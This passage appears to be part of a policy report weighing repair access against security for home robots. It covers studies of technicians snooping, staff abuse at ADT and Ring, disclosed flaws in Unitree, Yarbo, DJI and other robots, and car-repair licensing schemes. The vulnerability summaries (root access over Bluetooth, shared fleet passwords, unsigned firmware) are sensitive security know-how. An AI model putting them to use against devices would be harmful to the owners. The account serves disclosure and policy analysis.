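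Together, the two tests found snooping in 15 of 28 monitored repairs, or 54%, with an interval of about 36% to 70%. This estimate is rough because neither test chose its shops at random and both put intimate pictures on the devices as bait. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few rogue technicians snoop.

### Why the tests can't settle the question

Technicians snooped in one of four repairs at national providers and five of eight at smaller ones. Manufacturers might cite this difference, but it could easily be luck. If both groups had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.55). The national figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 70%, and it comes from just two companies.

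The test was too small to settle the question, even if the result had been much more lopsided. If all six snoopers had worked for regional and local providers rather than national chains, p would still have been 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A new test would need roughly 30 monitored repairs in each group to have a good chance of confirming a gap as wide as the one in Guelph. If the true snooping rates were 40% and 50%, it would need nearly 400 in each.

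A "national" provider is also not necessarily an authorised one. Ceci and colleagues used the word for big-box stores that belong to publicly traded companies operating across North America. Such a store may be authorised by one manufacturer but not another, and a local shop may be authorised too. One laptop maker outsourced its repairs to two national providers, but the researchers don't say whether those were the two they tested. They also chose only local shops with a website and at least 3.5 stars on Google Maps, so independents as a whole may behave worse than the local shops tested.

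The Canadian tests show that technicians at well-known businesses sometimes misbehave, but they are not firm evidence about whether manufacturer approval makes a difference. A better experiment would take one brand of device to approved and unapproved shops and compare the results.

Individual cases show that technicians in manufacturers' own networks have misbehaved too. Ceci and colleagues cite a customer who accused an Apple store technician of stealing her nude photographs in 2019. Apple also acknowledged an "egregious violation" of its policies at one of its vendors in 2016, and said it had since strengthened its vendor rules. Among independent repairers, they cite employees of a phone repair business who stole and distributed customers' nude pictures for more than seven years. We can't calculate rates of abuse from these cases because nobody knows how many repairs each group did or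 how many thefts went unreported.

Repairers without a manufacturer's approval can also have good reasons to behave well. *Data Repair* (2026), a study of people who recover lost files in Bangladesh, found that they promised confidentiality when they took on an organisation's data, partly because a reputation for discretion brought more work. One repairer charged organisations two to three times the usual price. These are the repairers' own accounts, so they may be flattering. A household that has its robot repaired once every few years also has much less influence over a shop than a company that sends it regular business.

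### The ADT technician

The laptop tests are weak evidence of how technicians behave inside customers' homes. A Dallas-area technician for ADT, an American home security company, added his own email address to customers' accounts, which let him watch live video from their homes. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021), he admitted to secretly accessing about 200 accounts more than 9,600 times over four and a half years, or almost six times a day. He noted which homes had attractive women in them, and he watched people naked and having sex. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison.

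The ADT technician tampered with customers' accounts by adding himself as a user. An added user stays on the system after the technician leaves, and ADT acknowledged that this one could operate the customer's app as a verified user, which no repair required. He sometimes told customers that he needed to add himself temporarily to "test" the system. Those customers had agreed to a short test, not to years of surveillance, so it is fair to count these cases as tampering too.

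Most of the laptop technicians only snooped and, apart from the repair, left the laptop much as it was. The three who cleared the list of recent files did alter something, which could count as tampering under a strict definition, but it gave them no further access. The shop that claimed to have removed viruses is harder to classify because it installed software the customer hadn't asked for, possibly just to make the job look bigger.

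A customer was able to catch the ADT technician because he had made a visible change to their account, an unfamiliar email address that the customer called to report, according to ADT (2020). The company investigated, found 220 affected customers, dismissed the technician and reported him to the police. Its own supervision had missed him for years. He was a senior supervisor who had been at the company for 17 years, according to the Dallas Morning News, as quoted in Slashdot's *4+ Years in Prison for Home Security Worker Who Accessed Security Cameras*.

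Manufacturers can take some comfort from how the case ended, because ADT knew who had visited each home and could trace and call every victim. But it did this only after a customer noticed the problem. Until then, the technician's job had given him a steady supply of homes and a service tool that could add users.

Most of ADT's response dealt with the system rather than with who was allowed to service it. Customers now get an email when somebody adds a user, and a list of authorised users after each visit and every quarter. The company also said it would change the software to prevent this kind of abuse and would automatically look for unusual account activity. All of these measures would work just as well with independent technicians.

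A home visit also gives a technician the chance to snoop on things unrelated to the job. In September 2026, police in Irvine, California, arrested a cable installer on suspicion of sending an explicit video from a customer's phone to himself (Aragon, 2026, *Cable installer arrested after allegedly sending customer’s explicit video to himself*). Police thought there might be other victims. The allegation, if true, is of copying rather than tampering.

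### Misuse by manufacturers' own staff

A manufacturer that repairs its own products still has to trust its remote staff. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting any employee or contractor open customers' private videos. One employee allegedly watched thousands of bedroom and bathroom recordings belonging to at least 81 women, searching for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom", according to CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges*. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case.

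Ring's own controls, like ADT's, did not catch the employee. PhillyVoice reports that he watched for up to an hour a day over three months in 2017, until a female colleague told a supervisor, who at first dismissed her concerns. The FTC also said Ring couldn't work out how many other employees had done the same, because it had no basic system for monitoring who watched what. So there is no misconduct rate for Ring's staff either, in this case because the company failed to keep the records.

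The nearest case with a home robot involves iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum. In 2020 its test robots took pictures inside homes, and gig workers in Venezuela labelled them to help train its software. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), the workers shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet and another of a child.

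iRobot stressed that the pictures came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent forms, not from customers. But its test agreement had also promised that outside companies handling the data would be vetted and bound by strict confidentiality. Several testers said they hadn't understood that strangers would look at the pictures. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI, the company that had hired the workers, after reporters asked about the leak.

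Although the labellers weren't technicians and didn't change anybody's robot, their case matters because they were part of the manufacturer's approved supply chain. A rule that kept independent technicians away from Roombas would not have stopped them. Such a rule wouldn't stop NEO's remote operators from abusing their access either, and customers will have to rely on 1X to supervise them.

### Why there are no known cases with home robots

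There appears to be no public case of a technician tampering with a home robot. That is mildly reassuring about robot vacuums, because technicians have repaired them for years and somebody would probably have noticed widespread crude tampering by now. The lack of cases is almost no evidence about humanoids and robot dogs, because few households own one and fewer still have had one repaired.

Victims of this kind of abuse also rarely find out. Ceci and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had a total of 79 devices repaired. None had found any sign that a technician had invaded their privacy, and five said they wouldn't know how to look. If technicians had snooped on a tenth of those devices, about eight cases would have gone unnoticed. The ADT technician's abuse continued for four and a half years, even though he left his email address where customers could see it.

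Tampering is probably rarer than snooping because it takes more effort and is riskier for the technician. Ceci and colleagues reported no cases of technicians planting spyware or leaving themselves a way back into a laptop, but they had only 12 usable logs. If one technician in ten did such things, a sample of that size would include none of them more than a quarter of the time.

Applying the 50% snooping rate to robots would be a mistake, because the researchers put tempting photographs on an ordinary laptop, where any technician would know how to find them. A robot may store its maps and recordings in unfamiliar formats or on the manufacturer's servers, and someone replacing a leg motor may never need to open them. The ADT case is probably a better comparison for a home robot, because both involve cameras in private rooms, an account that several people can use, and a technician with a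 reason to be in the settings. However, one case can't show how common the behaviour is.

### The cost of distrust

Some people leave broken devices unrepaired because they fear snooping, even when the technician would have been honest. Ceci and colleagues surveyed 112 people, recruited mostly through online advertisements. Privacy was a factor in 26 of 79 cases where a broken phone or tablet went unrepaired, and in 23 of 70 cases for computers. Half of the 86 respondents who had used a commercial repairer said privacy concerns made them reluctant to do so.

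Privacy concerns deter some people from having devices repaired, but price and age seem to matter more. The University of Guelph's *Digital Privacy in Electronics Repair Industry Worrisome, Says U of G Prof* (2023) describes a third of broken devices as never repaired "because of privacy concerns", but respondents could give several reasons, and cost came up in 46 of the 79 phone and tablet cases. In the interviews, privacy was the main reason in only 2 of 42 decisions not to repair a device.

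People who go ahead with a repair tend to rely on reputation. Seventeen of the 30 interviewees said they hadn't considered any risks before the repair, often because they trusted a well-known store or brand. Ceci and colleagues argue that customers confuse technical skill with trustworthiness, and recommend random audits and mystery shoppers for repairers of every size, similar to restaurant inspections. Khan, one of the researchers, has also suggested cameras facing the workbench.

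Distrust of technicians could do more harm with robots than with phones, because a robot with a slipping leg joint may fall on a child, while a cracked phone screen mostly inconveniences its owner. Manufacturers who warn customers about strangers in the home may persuade some to put off repairs, particularly where the nearest authorised technician is far away or expensive.

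## What known robot security flaws show about service and update access

Restricting who can repair a robot protects it only from attackers who would need a repairer's access. Hardly any of the publicly known flaws in home robots require that access. Strangers could have exploited most of them over the internet or from outside the house, and some of the most serious came from remote access that manufacturers had built for their own support staff. The main exception is a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog that lets someone with physical access permanently alter the robot's software. The owner can't check whether this has happened.

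On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. It gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses require physical access. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an attacker could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses (79%) over a network or from nearby, while only 8 required someone to touch the hardware.

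The database probably understates the danger from physical access, because it contains only reported flaws and researchers have more to gain from reporting remote ones. For example, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree paid $4,000 for a flaw in its G1 humanoid that worked over Bluetooth and $1,000 for one that needed a connection to the robot's own network. A security company, VicOne, also helped build the database. Even so, flaws that need physical access would have to be severely under-reported to explain the gap between 897 and 8.

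### Remote access for the manufacturer's staff

Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote access service. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported in March 2025 that it gave Unitree, and anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot over the internet. Unitree said outsiders had obtained the key to a service run by another company, and that it had shut the service down. Using this access did not require opening the robot, and owners had never agreed to it because nobody had told them it existed.

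Makris found a similar arrangement in 2026 in Yarbo's garden robots, which mow lawns and clear snow. Yarbo had given its engineers permanent access to every robot, and all the robots shared one root password. An outsider could collect owners' Wi-Fi passwords, watch through the cameras and re-arm a mower after somebody had pressed the emergency stop, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes how Makris demonstrated the danger by driving a mower in the United States at a journalist from Germany, where he was at the time. Fox News reported that roughly 6,000 robots were affected, while TechSpot reported that Makris could see information from about 11,000 devices.

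Yarbo's owners could do very little about the remote service. AHA!'s public disclosure record, *CVE-2026-7413*, notes that the settings had no option to turn it off and that it survived a factory reset. The Verge reported that each firmware update restored the default root password, so an owner who managed to change it would have been protected only until the next update.

Yarbo's robots also restored certain files if someone deleted them. The company said it designed this for reliability, to prevent the accidental loss of critical files. That is plausible, but it also made the remote access harder for owners to remove, which shows that a mechanism that protects a robot's software from tampering can also protect something the owner never wanted there.

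Support staff may not have known how much access the company had. In a forum thread, *What information does yarbo have access to?*, one owner wrote that a support worker had said they could see logs and the status of parts but could not drive the robot or watch its camera. The worker may have been honestly describing their own tool, but the connection behind it gave root access, which allows far more.

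Kenneth Kohlmann, a co-founder of Yarbo, conceded that the "core technical findings are accurate". The company disabled the remote connections and reset the root passwords. It also promised that staff would need the owner's authorisation to connect in future, and that a log would record who had connected, when, why and for which job. In a later update, Yarbo replaced the shared connection credentials with separate ones for each robot. Yarbo first planned to keep remote diagnosis with these restrictions, but then agreed to remove it and let customers choose whether to install it, according to the journalist Hollister.

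These promises closely resemble the licensed and recorded access that some people want for repairers, but Yarbo applied them to its own employees. Customers mostly have to trust the company that the fixes work. The promises don't help independent technicians, because Yarbo intends to limit remote diagnosis to its own authorised staff.

### Servers that didn't check who owned the robot

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a flaw that software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found while trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers accepted the credentials for his own vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them, in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes, but he told The Verge about the problem instead.

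The fault was in DJI's servers and had nothing to do with repair. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company's own staff found the fault in late January 2026, before two researchers reported it, and that DJI has fixed it without owners having to do anything. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. The fix took more than one attempt, since TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* described the flaw as not yet fully fixed. DJI also lists three security certifications that the Romo vacuum holds, but doesn't say whether it had them before the flaw came to light. A certificate for a robot may not cover mistakes on the manufacturer's servers.

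Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the credentials from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, but he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in a day of watching one region. SharkNinja fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal gained access in October to 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently every active robot made by Energize Lab.

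The Shark flaw started with physical access to a single robot, which an attacker can get by buying one, as tokay0 did. Keeping independent technicians away from the insides of vacuums therefore wouldn't prevent this kind of attack. When one robot's credentials give access to thousands of others, the manufacturer is in effect relying on every customer to be honest.

### Bluetooth and the Unitree robots

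In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in how Unitree's robots join a Wi-Fi network. Someone within Bluetooth range could use it to get root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, because they share firmware. The flaw was in the set-up process that every new owner goes through, so it did not depend on a repair or a service tool.

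BeyondMachines reported that there was no official patch when the researchers went public. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advised owners to keep the robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he said in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. If he is right, locking owners out of their robots can leave the owners less safe while they wait for the manufacturer's fixes.

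At a conference in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit* that another Unitree flaw, a weakness in the company's cloud service, had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) traced another problem to robot makers' phone apps. An attacker on the same home network could send a Unitree robot dog false commands and make it suddenly collapse.

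Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, spent about three months on the G1 and disclosed two further flaws in August 2026. One could give root access to someone connected to the robot's own network, and the other to someone within Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth attack relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which gave any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking that they owned the robot. Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through the G1, replace its AI models or disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. A compromised G1 could also attack another one nearby, although he tested this with only two robots in the same room.

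Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. The remaining faults, in the robot's firmware, took longer. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware version would fix them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

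### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

Most of these researchers studied one product closely, but the March 2026 study *Cybersecurity AI* covered three, with an AI agent doing most of the analysis. The researchers gave the agent each product's name but no technical documents. It looked for ways in, tested them and worked out what an attacker could do with them, while people guided it and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's servers. It found 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in a HOOKII robot lawnmower, 12 in the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and 17 in a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The team rated 16 of them critical, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026).

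A maintenance service on the HOOKII lawnmower required no password and gave root access to anyone on the same network. The mower also held credentials that were identical across the fleet, which the researchers could use to reach 267 connected robots and see their locations. HOOKII sends broken mowers to its own service centres or factory, but this did not protect owners from these flaws.

Somebody else may have noticed the security flaw in HOOKII's systems. The researchers found that an outside connection had downloaded about 725 megabytes from the company's server over 49 days. They don't say who made the connection, and it could have been a legitimate customer or business partner.

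The researchers found that the exoskeleton's manufacturer had left working access to a mailbox that they estimated held 3,300 support emails, and to a database of customer tickets with email addresses and photographs of devices. This exposed the details of customers who had asked the manufacturer for help, as a rule against independent repair would require owners to do. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner both accepted commands from strangers within Bluetooth range. Those commands could include turning off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass.

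All three manufacturers heard about the flaws before publication. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers don't report any completed fixes.

Two of the groups behind the study sell robot security, so they benefit if manufacturers are frightened. Alias Robotics, which built the AI agent, markets a protection product for robots, and IOActive, where one co-author works, sells security assessments. They also assigned the severity ratings themselves. They confirmed most of the findings with working tests, but they identified two of the exoskeleton flaws only by reading its code and never confirmed a suspected fault that might reverse its motors. The study covered only three robots, which can't represent the whole market.

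### Whether anyone can now find such flaws

*Cybersecurity AI* concludes that anyone with good AI tools can now do work that once took months of specialised research. The evidence for this is mixed. The agent needed about 7 hours for all three robots, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts, but the researchers acknowledge these were not controlled measurements. A separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. The people guiding the agent were also professional robot hackers, who would have recognised a promising lead or a false alarm more easily than a beginner.

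Azdoufal's experience is better evidence that AI has lowered the skill required. He used an AI coding assistant to find out how the Romo communicated with DJI's servers, and he wasn't looking for a security flaw. But he was a software engineer, and DJI's mistake was easy to exploit. Laflamme's three months on the G1 suggest that a deeper attack on a more complicated robot can still take an expert a long time. Even so, the Romo case supports the argument that secret repair manuals mainly hinder honest repairers.

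### Unsigned updates in 2017 and 2026

Lucas Apa, IOActive's co-author on the March study, had surveyed more than a dozen robots with Cesar Cerrudo in 2017. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, including unsigned firmware updates, in robots from companies such as SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots. Four of the six manufacturers they contacted replied. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to patch.

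The same problem appeared nine years later in the window cleaner and the exoskeleton. The window cleaner accepted new firmware without checking a signature. The exoskeleton relied on a checksum, a short number computed from the file. A checksum catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum to match.

IOActive says none of the three consumer robots had any of the basic protections it recommended in 2017. But the details it gives about updates cover only the exoskeleton and the window cleaner. The 2017 survey also included industrial and research robots, so comparing it with three consumer products can't show whether robots in general have improved. Still, it is discouraging that companies were selling robots in 2026 with a weakness researchers had publicised in 2017.

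INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a related weakness in Unitree's updates. The company's robots could accept update files that an outsider had altered, and the problem appeared to affect every model it offered in February 2026. At that time, nobody had published a way to get such a file onto a robot through the normal update process. That is reassuring about strangers, but less so about technicians, who load software as part of their job.

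Both sides of the argument over repair can cite weak update checks. Supporters of open repair can say that these robots were insecure when they left the factory. Manufacturers can reply that until they fix the checks, anyone who services such a robot has a lot of control over it. But that includes authorised technicians, and a proper signature check would protect owners from them as well.

### Physical access to the Go2

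Manufacturers can fairly object that most of this evidence doesn't address the risk from repairers. A dishonest repairer can still do harm with a vacuum, even if a flaw already exposes 7,000 of them over the internet. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers the manufacturers' best technical evidence. It describes ten flaws in the Unitree Go2, nine of them in its wireless connections, phone app, accounts and conversational AI. The tenth allowed someone with physical access to make lasting changes to the robot's software, and a legitimate owner could not have verified the robot's state afterwards.

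This is more serious than one flaw in ten might suggest. DJI and SharkNinja fixed their problems on their own servers, which protected every customer at once. A server fix would not necessarily remove something a technician had hidden in one robot. As manufacturers close the easier remote routes, physical access will probably account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

Manufacturers can also point out that researchers discovered nearly all of the remote flaws, usually without any sign that criminals had used them. But the ADT technician's abuse of customers' cameras has already harmed families, so that kind of attack deserves concern along with those that researchers have demonstrated.

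However, the ADT technician worked for the company that installed the cameras, and the Go2 finding also gives little reason to prefer authorised technicians, because it applies to anyone who has the robot for long enough, including a courier or a previous owner. Restricting repair would give fewer people that opportunity, but those who still had it could tamper just as much, and the owner would be no better at noticing. Huang and colleagues recommend protecting the firmware and call for software that outsiders can audit. Both measures would help regardless of who did the repair.

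### Which view each case supports

| Case | Who could have used it | Where the access came from | Fixed? | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Go1 remote service** (2025) | Anyone with the key | Manufacturer's remote access | Yes, according to Unitree | Open repair |
| **Unitree set-up flaw** (2025) | Anyone in Bluetooth range | Wi-Fi set-up | Not at disclosure; Unitree promised updates | Open repair, weakly |
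| **G1 flaws** (2026) | Anyone in Bluetooth range or on the robot's network | Robot software and cloud service | Cloud part yes; firmware fix unconfirmed | Manufacturer control of updates, but not of repair |
| **Yarbo mowers** (2026) | Anyone with the shared password | Manufacturer's support access | Largely, according to Yarbo | Licensed and recorded access |
| **DJI Romo** (2026) | An ordinary owner | Manufacturer's servers | Yes | Manufacturer control of updates, but not of repair |
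| **Mower, exoskeleton and window cleaner** (2026) | People nearby or online | Maintenance, update and cloud systems | No fixes reported | Open repair, if updates carry signatures |
| **Go2 physical access** (2025) | Anyone handling the robot | Physical access | Unclear | Manufacturer control or licensing |

These flaws support the case for open repair mainly because outsiders found nearly all of them, often by examining robots they owned. Yarbo's mowers would probably still have a hidden remote connection if Makris had not investigated them. But none of the cases involved an independent technician, so they don't show that independent technicians are trustworthy.

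The case for manufacturer control is stronger for updates than for repair. DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree could correct mistakes on their servers for all their customers, which no network of local repair shops could have done. That is a good reason to let a manufacturer send security fixes, provided that it doesn't also use updates to undo the owner's precautions, as Yarbo did.

Yarbo's case is the strongest support for licensed and recorded access, but it suggests that the rules should cover manufacturers' staff as well as independent repairers. Yarbo's own engineers had access to thousands of robots. The company promised to make them ask permission and leave a record, but only after an outsider had exposed the arrangement.

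## What car repair shows about licensing technicians

For years the car trade has held independent technicians to rules like those that Yarbo promised for its own staff. Its licensing schemes show that technicians can get sensitive access without working for the manufacturer, and that the licence itself need not cost much. The schemes protect less well against a licensed technician who decides to misbehave, because they rely heavily on owners noticing that something is wrong.

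### Why workshop tools became a security matter

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control the engine, brakes, locks and other parts over shared internal networks. Mechanics read and reprogram them through a diagnostic port that US law requires. Researchers showed that someone connected to these networks could override the brakes and the engine. Critics thought the threat unrealistic because a person with that much access could cut the brake lines instead.

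In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues answered the critics in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They took control of an ordinary sedan without direct physical access, by routes that included Bluetooth, the mobile phone network and diagnostic equipment that mechanics widely used. The laptops that ran this equipment were typically connected to the internet, as some manufacturers required, so an outsider who broke into one at a dealership could then attack any car the dealership serviced.

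This kind of attack doesn't need a dishonest mechanic, so checking technicians' backgrounds would do nothing to prevent it. It works as well at a manufacturer's own dealership as at an independent garage. The study covered one car and is 15 years old, but a workshop that connects the same laptop to dozens of home robots would run a similar risk.

Some carmakers have since added a gateway module, which sits between the diagnostic port and the car's internal networks. It typically lets any tool read fault codes but blocks commands that change something until an approved user signs in. This protects well against a stranger with a cheap tool, but less well against an infected laptop, because the honest mechanic using it will sign in and open the gateway.

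### How an American technician gets access

The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a nonprofit founded by carmakers and the independent repair trade, runs the main American scheme. Since 2007 its registry has let approved locksmiths and technicians obtain key codes and reset immobilisers, according to Autobody News' *Bridge OEM Collision Repair Info Gap, Prevent High-Tech Car Theft with NASTF*. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting without the right key, so a car thief would want the same access.

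The technician first has to pass a background check. NASTF's *Policy Section I Membership* (2026) and its companion policies exclude anyone with an arrest for stealing or misusing a vehicle, and anyone who in the past five years finished a sentence for a felony involving theft, fraud or violence. Applicants also need proof of a real business, two references and $1 million of liability insurance. NASTF usually takes two to three weeks to approve them.

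The licence belongs to a named person, not the shop. The technician confirms each login on a single registered phone with location services on, and NASTF bans software that hides the user's location.

For each job, the technician must be with the customer and the car. They compare the customer's driving licence with the car's title or registration, and check that the identification number on the papers matches the car's. Under NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025), they complete an authorisation form within five days of getting the information from the carmaker. The carmaker may therefore release a code before anyone but the technician has seen the customer's papers.

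The technician may use the code only once, and may not store it, send it electronically or mail a finished key to anybody. These limits depend mostly on technicians obeying them, since nothing physically stops them from writing a code down.

Finally, the system records the transaction, and NASTF can audit any user without giving a reason. If police or insurance investigators link a stolen car to a technician's account, NASTF immediately suspends the account during the investigation.

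A suspended technician can usually appeal to a committee of seven that includes repairers, carmakers, locksmiths and tool companies. But the technician can't see NASTF's internal evidence or find out who is on the committee, and has no legal recourse afterwards, according to NASTF's policy. Some secrecy may be necessary to protect police investigations. The process is still harsh for someone whose living depends on the licence, and it shows that an independent licensing body won't necessarily be fair.

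NASTF also offers two smaller licences for people who don't need to make keys:

| Licence | What it allows | Background check | NASTF's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic Professional** | Diagnosis through the gateways of Hyundai, Genesis and Kia cars from 2018 onwards | At NASTF's discretion | Free |
| **Assisted reprogramming, field technician** | Security-related reprogramming that a licensed specialist carries out remotely | Yes | $45 for each of the first five jobs in a year, then free |
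| **Vehicle Security Professional** | Keys, security codes and immobiliser resets | Yes | $435 for two years |

Assisted reprogramming suits a body shop that rarely deals with immobilisers and can't justify buying the tools. The shop uploads the car's details and ownership papers, and a specialist reviews them before connecting to the car, so a second person has to approve the job before it starts. The specialist is paid only for jobs they approve, which weakens the check somewhat, but they also risk losing their own licence if they approve a job they shouldn't.

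### Europe's single certificate

European Union rules require carmakers to publish the security information that repairers need. SERMI, an association run jointly by carmakers and independent repairers, sets the terms of access. According to ILAC's *SERMI scheme*, an accredited inspection body first approves the business and then authorises individual employees by name. Both approvals last five years. A central "trust centre" then issues each employee a digital certificate and a PIN. When someone signs in to a carmaker's website, the trust centre confirms to the site that the person has permission.

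Repairers used to apply to each carmaker separately, but one certificate now covers all carmakers, according to ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body. The inspection bodies manage each employee's status through software from the company that runs the trust centre (Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Conformity Assessment Bodies*). They must have no conflicts of interest, and they investigate complaints of misuse and report the results to the trust centre, which may then revoke a certificate (Garage Talk's *Voluntary SERMI UK scheme offers minimal business case for garages*). A carmaker would therefore find it hard to shut out a competing garage by refusing it a licence.

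SERMI covers only security-related work, not routine servicing or standard diagnostics, according to IMI's *SERMI Explained*. Licensing covers more work in the United States, where some technicians need a NASTF credential even to get through a gateway and diagnose a fault.

The legal obligation on carmakers seems to matter a great deal. The United Kingdom launched its own version of SERMI on 1 April 2026, but made it voluntary for manufacturers. Garage Talk doubted that garages would gain much from a certificate that only some carmakers accept. A voluntary scheme for home robots would probably have the same problem, because the manufacturers most determined to keep repairs to themselves could decline to join.

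### Cost and abuse

NASTF's technicians carried out more than 471,000 secure transactions in a year, according to CollisionWeek's *NASTF Highlights SDRM Vetting as Programming-Tool Vehicle Theft Threats Evolve* (2026). So licensing can work on a large scale. Most garages can afford the full licence, which costs about $218 a year before insurance.

Manufacturers' software is a much bigger expense. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) found that 88% of the independent mechanics surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software or couldn't afford it. About one in five repairs at independent shops needs such software, and the mechanics estimated that buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting took 1.25 hours each time. Wiens and colleagues put the national cost at $12 billion a year. That figure is rough, since it comes from a model based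 on a survey, and they campaign for repair rights. But it suggests that tool fees like GE's could shut out small robot repairers even if the licence were cheap.

Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to stop carmakers from requiring gateway logins for regular repairs. They reasonably worry that restrictions will spread. As early as 2018, Donny Seyfer, NASTF's executive officer, said carmakers were considering the same credential for jobs such as calibrating a car's radar, which affects safety but has little to do with theft.

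There is less evidence on abuse, and the best of it is old. According to FenderBender's *NASTF working to stop VSP code sharing* (2018), NASTF flagged roughly 1,300 of its 6,000 accounts in 2018 because users had shared their credentials or hadn't filed the forms proving who their customers were. Some had given their logins to brokers who resold key codes and let people think they were connected to NASTF, while others had shared them with colleagues. Seyfer said vehicles had been stolen that way.

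Most of those users may have been careless about paperwork rather than criminal, and FenderBender doesn't say how many cars thieves took. But these users had passed a background check, and many ignored the rules that made the check useful. NASTF has since moved its customer forms online and tied each account to one phone, which should make sharing harder. There seem to be no newer public figures on how often users share accounts or how many applicants NASTF refuses, and none on either for SERMI.

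Even rare abuse by licensed technicians could give thieves a steady supply of keys. If one NASTF transaction in 10,000 were dishonest, there would be about 47 dishonest transactions a year. Americans reported more than a million vehicle thefts in both 2022 and 2023, so this abuse might account for only a tiny share of thefts.

Criminals also try to get licences of their own. One person applied to NASTF with altered copies of licences and an insurance certificate that a real company had posted on its website to reassure customers. NASTF couldn't verify the applicant's identity and closed the account, according to NOLN's *NASTF Cautions Businesses on Avoiding Identity Theft*. NOLN called it "another" such account, so it wasn't the first attempt.

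Other thieves avoid the registry. NASTF told CollisionWeek that sophisticated gangs increasingly use programming tools to create keys and disable tracking. Autobody News reported that some thieves have broken into locksmiths' vans or ambushed locksmiths to get the tools. NASTF's answer was to have independent toolmakers require a licence number before a tool will add a key or reset an immobiliser, so that stolen tools can't be used for either. Seyfer admitted that the requirement was "kinda punishing the good actors". The tools' other functions would stay open to everyone.

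A licence protects only official access to a robot. Unofficial tools will certainly appear for popular robots too, particularly now that AI agents can do much of the reverse engineering. Tying tools to their users would help, but only if the robot also rejected commands from tools outside the scheme.

### The Massachusetts dispute

Many cars use telematics, meaning they send fault codes and other data to their manufacturers over the mobile network. In November 2020, 74% of Massachusetts voters approved the Data Access Law. It requires carmakers that use telematics to provide a standardised "open access platform" through which owners can see this data in an app and pass it to a repairer of their choice (Bigelow (2025), in *2026 Shaping Up to Be Big Year for Access to Vehicle-Generated Telematics*).

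The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, sued that December, citing security. It argued that the law allowed carmakers to control access only through a shared platform covering all models, and that no such platform existed, so in practice they could have no controls at all. The Alliance said this would put them in breach of federal vehicle safety law, which overrides state law.

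The state's attorney general replied that carmakers could comply immediately by switching off telematics in Massachusetts, and two of them did. Within months they could also offer a wireless adapter that plugs into the diagnostic port, according to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025). The federal road safety regulator objected to the law in June 2023 but later seemed to accept short-range wireless access as a way to comply. This is a sensible compromise because an attacker would at least have to be near the car.

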